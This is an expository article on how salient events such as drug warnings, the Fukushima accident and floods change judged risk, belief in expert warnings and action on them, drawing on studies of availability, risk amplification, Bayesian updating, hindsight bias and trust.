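# How salient events affect whether expert warnings about technological risk are believed and acted on

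## Warnings, salient events and the question of timing

Experts on a hazardous technology often warn of a harm years before it happens, or before anyone can tell whether it will. Whether people believe the warning and act on it depends partly on the evidence behind it and partly on what they have recently experienced. People can easily ignore a sound warning during a long period without a disaster, then find it persuasive after an explosion or an earthquake. This issue arises with medicines, flood defences, nuclear reactors and artificial intelligence.

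In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered a boxed warning, the strongest kind it can put on a medicine's label, for the heartburn drug cisapride. The drug had entered the American market in 1993 and had about 5 million users. The agency had 61 reports of harm, including four deaths. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) reports that after the warning, use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among people who had taken the drug before. The warning was the same for both groups, but the repeat users also had their own experience of taking cisapride without trouble.

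The two percentages probably refer to a later warning than the one Barron and colleagues link them to. *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs*, a study of insurance records, lists label changes and letters to prescribers in February and October 1995 and in June 1998. Barron and colleagues took the percentages from Walter Smalley and colleagues, who compared the year before the June 1998 action with the year after it. By then some repeat users could have been on the drug for five years. Smalley and colleagues focused mainly on patients whose other illnesses or medicines made cisapride dangerous, and the share of such patients among users fell by only about two percentage points at each of the three study sites.

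Experience may not explain the whole gap between new and repeat users. Repeat users had learned that the drug relieved their heartburn, people it suited badly had already stopped taking it, and renewing a prescription takes less thought than starting one. Barron and colleagues call cases like this suggestive, because nobody assigned patients to be new or repeat users.

Better data on another drug show the same lopsided response. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects for montelukast, an asthma medicine it had approved in 1998. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, tracked prescriptions in monthly groups of roughly 600,000 or more insured American patients. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not already on montelukast started it each month. That rate dropped at once by 1.7,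 nearly 30%, and stayed down. The share of all patients taking the drug fell gradually and was about 5% lower after two years. Even that figure may overstate how many people gave the drug up, since a fall in new starts also reduces the number of users. Experience with the drug may explain only some of the continued use. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that some existing patients, having had no psychiatric trouble, thought the benefit worth the risk, but that others never heard of the warning or had few other treatments left.

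A patient's own safe months say very little about whether a medicine carries a rare risk. If a medicine kills one user in 10,000, the other 9,999 take it unharmed, as all 10,000 would if it were harmless. Even large studies can be inconclusive. *Systematic review*, a survey of the heart safety of cisapride and related drugs, describes a study of almost 37,000 cisapride patients in Britain and Canada whose results were compatible with anything from a fifth of the ordinary rate of serious rhythm disorders to nearly ten times that rate. Cisapride mainly endangered susceptible people, though, so a safe year did give a repeat user some evidence of not being one of them. However, Barron and colleagues cite research on pregnancy suggesting that people rely too heavily on this kind of inference, since some women who have had unprotected sex without conceiving conclude that they are infertile.

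Janssen, the manufacturer, stopped selling cisapride in the United States in July 2000, apart from a limited programme for patients with no alternative. Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000) gives a total of 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, including 80 deaths, by the end of 1999, and attributes the decision to this mounting evidence. So a warning can lead to action as cases slowly accumulate, without any single dramatic event.

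### From event to action

A warning is a public statement by someone with relevant expertise that a harm is likely enough to call for action. The call for action makes a practical difference. Morrow et al. (2022) cite earlier research in which drug notices that told prescribers to change their practice, because the approved uses had changed, were associated with a 34% change in prescribing in the intended direction. Notices that only asked prescribers to be aware of a new risk were associated with an 11% change. The two kinds of notice may also have concerned different dangers, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

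Credibility is how likely an audience thinks it is that the warner is right and sincere. People may think an engineer is honest but mistaken, or well informed but trying to get a bigger budget. Judged risk is how likely and how bad people think a harm is, regardless of the actual risk. Uptake is action on a warning by individuals, organisations or governments, as distinct from belief in it. A salient event is an accident, attack or natural event vivid enough to draw wide attention to a danger.

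In the usual account, a salient event draws attention to a danger, which leads people to judge it to be larger. They may then think better of those who warned of it. Some of them act, or their governments do, and after a while the effect fades.

Any link can fail while the others hold. Somebody who watches a chemical plant burn on the news may become more afraid of chemical plants without learning that an inspector had warned about this one, in which case judged risk rises but the inspector's credibility doesn't change. A patient can believe a boxed warning and keep taking the pill because nothing else works. Regulators sometimes act on a technical file that the public has never heard of. The order can also change, since a trusted warner may raise judged risk before anything has happened.

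Barron and colleagues cite a 1989 review by Neil Weinstein that compared victims of accidents and disasters with people who had escaped them. Victims became more cautious, for example by wearing a seatbelt after a car crash, but the extra caution was surprisingly short-lived. There is little reason to expect it to last longer in people who only read about a crash.

### Three timings

A warning can come before an event, during or just after one, or after a long safe period.

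A warning can do the most good before an event, when people have no recent example and can judge it only by the argument and the warner's reputation. They also often have a good reason, such as money, convenience or habit, to hope that the argument is wrong.

During an event or just after it, examples are fresh in people's minds and officials may be looking for something to do. Political scientists call a short period when a proposal has an unusually good chance of being adopted a "policy window". But experts who issue a warning at such a time may lose credibility if they seem to be exploiting other people's misfortune.

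After a long safe period, people have formed habits that assume safety, and they have many good outcomes to weigh against a warning. Repeat users of cisapride were in this position.

"Before" and "after" refer to the event, while a safe period starts when the audience first encounters the hazard. One warning can therefore come early for some people and late for others, as the cisapride label did. And because nobody knows when the next accident will happen, a warning issued after twenty quiet years may turn out to have come six months before a disaster.

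On a strict view of probability, the order in which people receive the same information should make no difference. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, works by multiplication when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other:

odds after = odds before × strength of the warning × strength of the safe record

"Strength" here means how much more probable the observation is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose someone starts at odds of 1 to 9 that a product is dangerous. They hear a warning that is four times as probable if the product is dangerous as if it is safe, and see a safe record that is only 0.9 times as probable. Their odds become 1/9 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.4, a probability of about 29%, whichever came first. Barron and colleagues used this equality between early and late warnings as the benchmark for a set of laboratory experiments,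 and their participants departed from it.

### The availability heuristic

The best-known explanation of why events change how people judge risk comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*. They proposed that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes examples memorable.

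One of their experiments used recorded lists of 39 names, read out one every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex (such as Elizabeth Taylor or Richard Nixon) and 20 less famous people of the other (such as William Fulbright or Lana Turner). Some listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners said whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them chose the sex with the very famous names, which was the smaller group on every list.

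Tversky and Kahneman extended their argument from names to accidents by appealing to everyday experience, not an experiment. They suggested that many readers would have noticed that an accident feels more likely for a while after they pass an overturned car, and that accidental nuclear war feels more likely for a while after they watch a film about one. If the second observation is right, a vivid story can have some of the same effect as a real event. They also quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who had studied how people manage flood plains and found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. An event may therefore make people take a repeat of it seriously without making them more concerned about anything worse, so it may not help an expert who is warning of something worse.

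A companion experiment asked people whether letters such as K and R appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five letters in the test are more common in third place, yet 105 of 152 people favoured first place for most of them. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful repeat in 2016 with about 2,900 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation, a fair size for psychology.

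The cause of these errors is less certain. The famous names were easier to recall, but people also recalled more of them, so the result cannot show whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they remember. Later researchers tried to separate the two. In Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021), one critic argues that they failed, because selective publication alone could account for some 200 significant results in favour of ease, and the one replication with a plan registered in advance did not support the idea. Even if the critic is right, this weakens only one explanation for the errors about names and letters, not the evidence that people make them.

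Studies of how people judge causes of death cast more doubt on the usual story that news coverage shapes fear. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate yearly deaths from 41 causes, and concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes. They found a matching slant in newspapers, where homicide got 9.6 times as many reports as suicide despite being 23% less common. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) applied the same statistical tests to the original data and two later studies, one German and one Swiss. Media coverage was slanted in all three, but people's estimates were reliably slanted only in the original data, and the combined evidence favoured no slant in estimates. Further analyses suggested that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on deaths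 in the news.

Pachur's result does not rule out a jump in judged risk after an accident. His three samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and he compared the ranking of risks, which he calls a conservative measure. The estimates also reflect coverage in ordinary times, not in the week after a catastrophe. But his result means that heavy coverage of a danger is poor evidence that people fear it more than they did. To find out, researchers have to ask people, preferably both before and after the event.

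### Telling an event's effect from everything else

A panel study questions the same people before and after an event, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in who is answering. By contrast, *Changes in Practice Patterns of Clopidogrel in Combination with Proton Pump Inhibitors* examined prescribing after an FDA notice about taking a heart drug together with stomach-acid medicines. It treated each period as a separate snapshot, so it could not show whether patients had carried on, switched or stopped.

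Panels also have problems. Researchers can't schedule one around an accident, so the "before" answers usually come from a survey run for another purpose. People drop out between rounds, and answering a question once can change how they answer it the next time. If the event was national news, everyone in the panel heard about it, and researchers can't tell from the answers whether a change came from the event or from something else that month, such as an election or a price rise.

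A natural experiment addresses this last difficulty with a comparison group. Geography, chance or an official date exposes some people or products to an event and spares others, and the researcher subtracts the change in the spared group from the change in the exposed one. Shanmugam and colleagues needed a comparison group because the montelukast warning arrived in the same month as the COVID-19 lockdowns, which disrupted all medical care. They compared montelukast with other non-inhaled asthma medicines that had no new warning. The monthly trend in those medicines rose by about 0.1 users per 1,000 patients, while the montelukast trend fell by 0.9, so a general collapse in prescribing cannot explain the fall. The method relies on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In the clopidogrel case, two new stomach-acid medicines and a cheap generic reached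 the market at about the time of the notice, and any of them could have shifted prescriptions.

In a randomised experiment, the researcher randomly decides who sees a warning or reads about an accident. With enough participants, the groups differ only by chance in everything else, so a clear difference in their answers must come from what they saw. However, these experiments are less realistic than studies of actual events. Participants in the experiments by Barron and colleagues could lose at most $15 on a bad draw, and Barron and colleagues say that such studies cannot show how large the effect of timing is for warnings about HIV or medicines. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to experience a reactor accident, so they use articles, films or small losses of money instead. They often ask their questions within minutes, so the results can show that a vivid example can change a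 judgment, but not whether the change lasts a month.

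## How a vivid accident raises judged risk, and how long the rise lasts

The number of deaths in an accident poorly predicts how much it will change people's opinion of a technology. A train crash can kill dozens of passengers without changing opinion about railways, while a reactor accident that kills nobody can turn people in other countries against nuclear power. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviewed about a decade of research into why accidents differ in this way, much of it his own work with colleagues.

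Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear weapons, on characteristics such as how new the hazard was, whether people took it on voluntarily and whether it could kill many at once. The ratings tended to fall into two groups. One, which Slovic called "dread", covers hazards that people find frightening, hard to control and potentially catastrophic. The other covers hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood, or whose harm appears only years later. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgments followed yearly deaths more closely. In a ranking of 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first,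 while experts put it twentieth.

Slovic explained people's reactions to a particular accident by its signal value, meaning how much it seems to reveal about what could happen next. Suppose a railway has had 100 fatal accidents in 50 years. One more raises the average from 2 a year to 2.02, so passengers learn almost nothing about their own risk. Now suppose a new kind of plant has run for five years, and its engineers have promised a serious accident no more than once in 10,000 years. A single serious accident would cast doubt on their estimate, even if nobody died.

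A strong reaction to a small accident can therefore be reasonable. It can also be mistaken, because people may treat a local failure, such as a badly trained crew or a design that nobody else uses, as evidence about every plant of that kind. Much of the evidence on dread consists of ratings that the same people gave to the same hazards, so it shows what accompanies alarm better than what causes it.

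### From the accident to the public response

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues built signal value into a larger account of how societies respond to accidents. They took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal.

In their account, most people experience an accident only as information, which reaches them through a series of "stations": the scientists who assess the danger, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups, and friends and neighbours. Each station drops some details, adds an interpretation and passes the result on. Someone who hears the news then does the same for the next person.

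The selection of which risks get attention can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was worried about contaminated food and water, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, though it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about the cancer risk from food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

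Kasperson and colleagues named four features of information about a hazard that may make people's reaction stronger. The first is volume, because repeated stories draw attention away from other problems and revive memories of earlier accidents. They doubted that balanced coverage would help much, since reassuring statements may not cancel frightening ones. The second is open disagreement among experts, which makes people wonder whether anyone understands the hazard. The third is drama, as in the headline "Thousands Dead!" after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. The fourth is symbolism, as when the word "nuclear" brings mushroom clouds to mind.

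People then interpret the information using shortcuts such as the availability heuristic. They also look to their political and social groups, which may already have taken sides, and consider what the event signals. Kasperson and colleagues included signals from events other than accidents. For example, if a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding something, even though nobody has been hurt. Finally, a place or product can acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it.

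The resulting behaviour has effects of its own, which Kasperson and colleagues compared to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. A response can also increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

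The framework from Kasperson and colleagues is a useful list of things to look for, but it predicts little, because one can call a strong public reaction to an accident amplification and a weak one attenuation, as they did with the low interest in indoor radon and smoking. They also denied that there is a "true" risk apart from the social experience of it, which makes it hard to say what an amplified risk is larger than. In practice, they compared public concern with technical estimates. They called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks become controversial.

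Later work gave it some support. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, compared physical damage, media coverage and public perceptions with the social and economic effects that followed. It concluded that amplification substantially shaped those effects, but in ways that depended systematically on the kind of risk and event. Media coverage alone therefore does not determine public alarm. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message about a controversial topic from one person to the next along a chain. The perceived risk grew as the message travelled.

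The evidence that news coverage affects judged risk is weaker. Kasperson and colleagues relied on early findings that people's estimates of the main causes of death follow the amount of coverage, but Pachur's reanalysis has since weakened that claim for ordinary times. A major accident provides a different test, and when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, several research groups happened to have already collected data that they could compare with later responses.

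### Before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that left nearly 20,000 people dead or missing and disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Radiation caused no immediate deaths, but the accident was the second, after Chernobyl, to reach the top level of the international scale for nuclear events.

The largest measured change was in Lianyungang, a Chinese coastal city near the Tianwan nuclear plant and about 1,960 km from Fukushima. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) compares 300 questionnaires completed there in August 2008 with 368 completed between 30 March and 7 April 2011, about three weeks after the accident. Residents rated their agreement with 27 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Four statements were about acceptance, such as whether China should use nuclear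 power and whether the resident would welcome a plant in Lianyungang. Others covered the social and personal risk of accidents, the benefits of nuclear power, and trust in the government and nuclear companies.

| Average score, 1 to 5 | August 2008 | March–April 2011 | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged risk | 2.82 | 4.62 | +2.0 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 | −0.8 |
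| Trust | 3.15 | 2.81 | −0.4 |
| Acceptance | 3.34 | 2.65 | −0.7 |

The last column, calculated from the published averages, divides each change by the standard deviation of the answers. Judged risk rose by two standard deviations, which is very large for a survey. People disagreed widely about the risk in 2008, but by April 2011 most rated it near the top of the scale. Acceptance fell by about a third as much as judged risk rose, so people's fear of nuclear power grew far more than their opposition to it.

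The answers to single questions show the same thing. On the three questions about nuclear power in China generally, the share of supporters fell by 23 to 36 percentage points, but the share of opponents rose by only 6 to 11. Most of those who stopped supporting it took a middle position. On the question about a plant in the respondent's own city, however, opposition rose by 41 points. Acceptance fell most among people living within 20 km of the Tianwan plant, who had been more accepting than those living 20 to 40 km away. Huang and colleagues suggest that the nearer residents may have been more accepting before because they were used to the plant or preferred to believe it was safe, or because the most worried had moved away.

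Some of this change may not be due to Fukushima. The two surveys were more than two and a half years apart and had different respondents, so the difference includes the effect of anything else that changed opinion in Lianyungang between 2008 and 2011. But few other events could plausibly have raised judged risk by two standard deviations. The second survey also took place when news coverage was most intense, and Huang and colleagues did not follow up with the respondents.

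In *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the Swiss researchers Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed the same 790 people five months before the accident and directly after it. Their answers about acceptance, perceived risks, perceived benefits and trust all became less favourable to nuclear power. In a companion article, *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) added a third survey from October 2011 and analysed the 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland who had answered all three. They describe the average fall in acceptance as moderate.

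They also found high correlations between each person's answers at different times. If everyone in a group becomes half a point less favourable, the average falls but the order from keenest supporter to firmest opponent stays the same. This is roughly what happened in Switzerland, where people's views in autumn 2010 were still a good guide to their views a year later, after a nuclear disaster.

### How earlier attitudes limited the change

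Siegrist and Visschers concluded that people interpreted the Fukushima accident through what they already believed. For example, an opponent of nuclear power could see it as the disaster that critics had predicted, while a supporter could point out that Switzerland has no tsunamis.

Prior attitudes may also help explain why the change in Lianyungang was so much larger. Swiss voters had argued about nuclear power for decades, and many had firm opinions. The Tianwan plant had opened only in 2007, and in 2008 the average resident was close to neutral about nuclear power. People who have not made up their minds can shift their views further. This is only a guess, though, since the surveys also differed in their questions, timing and whether they followed the same individuals.

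In a longer Swiss study, *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) telephoned 561 people about 15 months before Fukushima and again about 20 months after it. People saw somewhat more risk after the accident, but this did not explain why some supporters had become opponents. The converts differed from the others in seeing fewer benefits in nuclear power than they had before.

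Fear may still have mattered despite that result. If nearly everyone became a little more worried, that could have pushed them all in the same direction without explaining why only some changed sides. Some of the fear may also have faded by late 2012. The Swiss government's decision in May 2011 to phase out nuclear power may have persuaded some people that the country could manage without it. People who have turned against a technology for any reason may also then find its benefits less impressive.

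Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly each attitude was associated with acceptance in the 2008 and 2011 Chinese surveys, and the two sets of estimates lead to different conclusions about why acceptance fell. With the 2008 estimates, the fall in perceived benefit would account for a drop in acceptance of about 0.42 points, and the rise in judged risk for only 0.13. With the 2011 estimates, the figures are 0.31 for benefit and 0.61 for risk. The accident therefore seems to have made judged risk matter more to people's opinion of nuclear power in Lianyungang, at least for a few weeks. Visschers and Siegrist found no such change in Switzerland, where risks, benefits and trust seemed to be related to acceptance in the same way before and after the accident.

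Differences between countries were at least as large as differences between people. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation* describes a national survey in Japan that ranked 51 hazards by how anxious people were about them. A nuclear accident rose from 19th in 2008 to 2nd in 2012. *Reconciling nuclear risk* reports that opposition rose notably and stayed higher in Germany and Switzerland, while opinion in Sweden, France and the United Kingdom changed less or only temporarily. Supporters in those three countries had taken in the news but kept their favourable view of nuclear power.

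The same thing had happened after Chernobyl, 25 years earlier. Huang and colleagues cite a comparison by Ortwin Renn in which opposition to nuclear power immediately after the accident rose by more than 30% in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by more than 20% in Austria, Italy and West Germany, and by 12% to 18% in five other countries, including the United Kingdom and Sweden. In the United States it hardly changed. Physical danger does not explain this order, because parts of Sweden received some of the heaviest fallout outside the Soviet Union. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry suggested that Americans may have thought a Soviet reactor had no bearing on their own. If so, the accident had little signal value for them, even though it was just as dramatic.

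After an accident, a group's judged risk can rise on one measure and fall on another, so a study that asks only one question can miss part of the change. In a small American study by Timothy McDaniels, also cited by Huang and colleagues, people dreaded nuclear power more after Chernobyl but rated its consequences as less severe.

### When news of disasters makes people take more risks

The Fukushima surveys all concern a single overwhelming event. A steady stream of information about disasters can have the opposite effect. In *Rare disaster information can increase risk-taking* (2016), Ben Newell, Tim Rakow and colleagues had volunteers play a computer simulation in which they repeatedly chose where to live and earned points worth money. Some regions offered better rewards but suffered occasional disasters. Players who also received reports of disasters elsewhere chose these risky regions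 more often than players who learned only what happened to their own home.

The likely explanation is that the reports also showed how rare disasters were. If a disaster strikes a region in one round out of 50, a player who follows that region sees it go unharmed and yield the higher reward in the other 49. Psychologists have often found that people give rare outcomes too little weight when they learn about a gamble by watching its results, but tend to give them too much weight when they read a description of the odds. Fuller information may also correct accidental caution, because a player who loses a house, moves away and hears no more about the region never learns how safe it was afterwards.

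Kasperson and colleagues had allowed for something like this, writing that direct experience can reassure people, as driving does, or alarm them, as floods and tornadoes do. But the experiment doesn't fit well with the idea that more coverage simply means more fear. It suggests that the effect depends on whether people also hear about the uneventful periods. Players in the simulation saw a running record that included those periods, whereas a newspaper reports a reactor explosion but not the hundreds of reactors that ran normally that day.

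The result supports only limited conclusions. Losing points in a game involves none of the dread that people feel about radiation. The players' choices also measured their willingness to take a risk for a reward, and someone can judge a danger correctly, or even exaggerate it, and still decide that the reward is worth the risk. If the uninformed players had been too cautious to begin with, taking more risks was an improvement. Still, the experiment shows that publicising every small accident could be a poor way to keep people worried about a rare catastrophe.

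### How quickly the effect fades

Researchers need many events and many years of records to measure how the rise in judged risk fades, and floods in the United States provide both. Most flood insurance there comes from a federal programme, which records how many policies it has in each community. Buying a policy is a way of acting on the risk that costs money.

Justin Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared these records with a list of floods that the president had declared disasters. His data covered more than 10,000 communities and floods from 1990 to 2007. Because different places flooded in different years, he had a natural experiment in which he could compare a flooded community with its own past and with communities that had not flooded.

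In the year after a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by about 9%, then declined steadily to its old level over about nine years. The 9% is relative to a low starting point. If 10% of households had been insured before the flood, for example, the increase would bring the share to 10.9%. The great majority of uninsured households therefore remained uninsured even after a flood in their town.

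Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but shared local television stations with one that had. Insurance take-up rose there too, by about a third as much. This is some of the best evidence that news of a disaster changes what people do, not just what they say in surveys. It also suggests that seeing a flood on television has a much weaker effect than experiencing one.

Gallagher found a jump after a flood, followed by a decline. If the underlying risk is stable, a well-informed household that keeps the whole record in mind should instead make a small adjustment and stick to it. Suppose a town has had 5 floods in 50 years, so its residents put the yearly chance at 10%. If it floods the next year, the record becomes 6 in 51, or 11.8%, compared with 5 in 51, or 9.8%, without that flood. The flood adds about 2 percentage points to the estimate, and nine years later, with no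 more floods, it still adds 1.7.

A model with forgetting fits this pattern better. In a simplified version, people revise their estimate every year like this:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × (1 if there was a flood this year, 0 if not)

The latest year now counts for a fifth of the estimate, and older years count for less and less. If the estimate again starts at 10%, a flood raises it to 28%, while a dry year lowers it to 8%. That difference of 20 percentage points shrinks by a fifth each year, to 2.7 points after nine years. The number 0.8 is only an illustration, but Gallagher found that a learning model of this general kind matched the insurance records best.

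"Forgetting" in Gallagher's model applies equally to people who never knew about past floods. Families who lived through a flood move away, and the buyers of their houses may know nothing about it. Insurance records also don't show whether a household without a policy has stopped worrying or is still worried but has decided to save the premium. Some people must buy a policy as a condition of receiving federal disaster aid, so the initial jump in policies is not purely a measure of fear.

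Concern about nuclear power in Japan has faded too, though the available surveys start late. Hagen, Opejin and Pijawka (2022), in *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time*, asked people in 2013 and 2016 how concerned they were about the safety of nuclear technology. In Tohoku, the region that includes Fukushima, the share who were "very concerned" fell from 40.9% to 31.0%, in samples of about 450 and 500. In the rest of Japan it fell from 33.7% to 29.6%. These declines, about a quarter in Tohoku and an eighth elsewhere, are somewhat slower than in Gallagher's communities, which would lose about a third of their extra insurance over three years if it disappeared at a constant rate.

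The comparison is rough. The 2010 survey has no figures for this question, so nobody can say how much of the Japanese concern in 2013 was due to the accident, and the sharpest fall may already have happened by then. People were also reminded of Fukushima as the clean-up continued and the government had to decide whether to restart other reactors. A flooded town, by contrast, may look normal within a few years. Still, five years after the accident, more than half of those surveyed, in Tohoku and elsewhere, chose one of the two highest levels of concern.

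### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs had proposed a general account of such rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event makes the public notice, and people become both frightened and confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would require, which often includes giving up some of their own money or convenience. Interest then declines as some people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem replaces this one in the news. In the last stage the issue gets little attention, though interest occasionally revives, and the agencies and programmes created at the height of concern often continue to operate.

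Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle. These problems hurt only a minority, are caused by arrangements that benefit the majority or some powerful group, and are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Nuclear power meets the first two conditions fairly well, but it meets the third only between accidents.

The flood records fit the pattern Downs described, a sudden rise followed by a long decline, but they fit his explanation less well. Downs thought that people lose interest partly because they discover how expensive a solution is, but the price of a flood policy is public and a household can buy one in an afternoon. Gallagher's households seem instead to have given the flood less weight as time passed. Insurance also fell all the way back to its earlier level, whereas Downs expected problems that had been through the cycle to keep somewhat more attention than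 those that had not.

*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, by Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, reports that Swiss news coverage of the benefits of nuclear energy returned to about its level before the accident, as one would expect if people had begun to think about what they would lose by giving it up. But coverage of its possible harms remained high, so the danger had not dropped out of the news.

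Opinion persisted even longer. German and Swiss opposition to nuclear power outlasted the emergency, and Japanese concern was declining but still widespread in 2016. Downs wrote about attention, and people can stop following a subject without changing their minds about it. His account is therefore a better guide to how long an accident stays in the headlines than to how long people believe the danger is real. It is also hard to refute because he gave no durations, so a decline over nine months and a decline over nine years would both count as stage four.

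## How an event changes the credibility of those who warned

The flood and nuclear studies mainly measured how people judged a danger and what they did about it, not what they thought of the experts who had warned them.

An event may not raise a warner's credibility at all, or it may raise it too much, since someone who predicts a disaster every year will probably be right eventually. Bayes' theorem provides a standard for how much an audience's opinion should change, which can be used to tell whether the audience has overreacted.

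### How much an event should count

Suppose an engineer warns that a common type of chemical plant has a dangerous flaw. Her audience thinks there is a 30% chance that she is right. If she is, the chance of a major explosion at one of these plants is 1% a year. If she is wrong, it is 0.1%, because plants sometimes explode for other reasons.

Statisticians call the strength of a piece of evidence, in the sense used in Bayes' theorem, its likelihood ratio. For an explosion it is 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10, so the audience's odds should rise tenfold:

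odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 30/70 × 10 = 4.3

Odds of 4.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 81%. The same calculation works for other observations:

| What the audience observes | Probability if she is right | Probability if she is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 81% |
| A year with no explosion | 99% | 99.9% | 0.99 | 29.8% |
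| An accident, after a vague warning | 5% | 4% | 1.25 | 35% |
| An accident equally likely either way | same | same | 1 | 30% |

In the third row, the engineer has warned only that "something serious" will go wrong in the chemical industry. Serious accidents happen there fairly often anyway, so another one does little to support her. The last row could describe an earthquake that would have destroyed even a perfectly designed plant. That should not change her credibility, even if newspapers bring up her warning again.

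The calculation does not depend on how dramatic the explosion was, unless she predicted its scale. A blast that kills 200 people is otherwise no better evidence of her credibility than one in an empty plant at night. An audience that believes her more because the pictures were worse is not following the standard.

The audience is right to react strongly to one explosion and weakly to one quiet year. It would take about 250 quiet years to cancel the effect of a single explosion, but the audience itself puts the chance of an explosion in any year at only 0.37%. On average, the rare large rise in belief therefore balances the small fall that is almost certain each year.

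### Hindsight bias

To do this calculation properly, people need the probabilities they would have given before the event, and they are bad at recovering them. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings, only one of which was true, and told another group no ending. People who heard an ending tended to rate it as more probable than people who heard none.

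Because of this bias, a man who gave the engineer a 30% chance of being right may remember having given her 60%, and conclude that she told him little he didn't know. He may also decide that plants of that age were bound to explode sooner or later, with or without the flaw. That raises his estimate of the probability of an explosion if she was wrong, which lowers the likelihood ratio and the credit she gets. A vague warner may benefit instead, because after an explosion "something serious" can sound like an exact description of what happened. People may then treat the warning as if its likelihood ratio had been 10 instead of 1.25. A written warning that specifies the harm, the place and a probability gives people a record to check their memories against.

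Hindsight bias is harder on experts who gave no warning. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) recount how prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Nobody can show that hindsight bias influenced the first verdict, but knowing about the earthquake would have made it harder for anyone to judge what the scientists should have said beforehand.

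### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people build trust slowly but can lose it through a single mishap, which he called the asymmetry principle. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe the experiment behind it, in which Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant. Some were favourable (the plant keeps good records) and some unfavourable (an inspection finds the records poor). The unfavourable statements lowered trust in the managers more than the favourable ones raised it.

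Some asymmetry between the effects of bad and good news on trust is reasonable. If the managers of the chemical plants say that the engineer is wrong, an explosion should lower the audience's confidence that they are right from 70% to 19%, while a quiet year should raise it only to 70.2%. The statements about record-keeping are harder to assess, because nobody knows how much more likely each is to be true of a well-run plant than of a badly run one. But if most plants keep good records, including the badly run ones, then poor records are much stronger evidence about how a plant is run than good records are.

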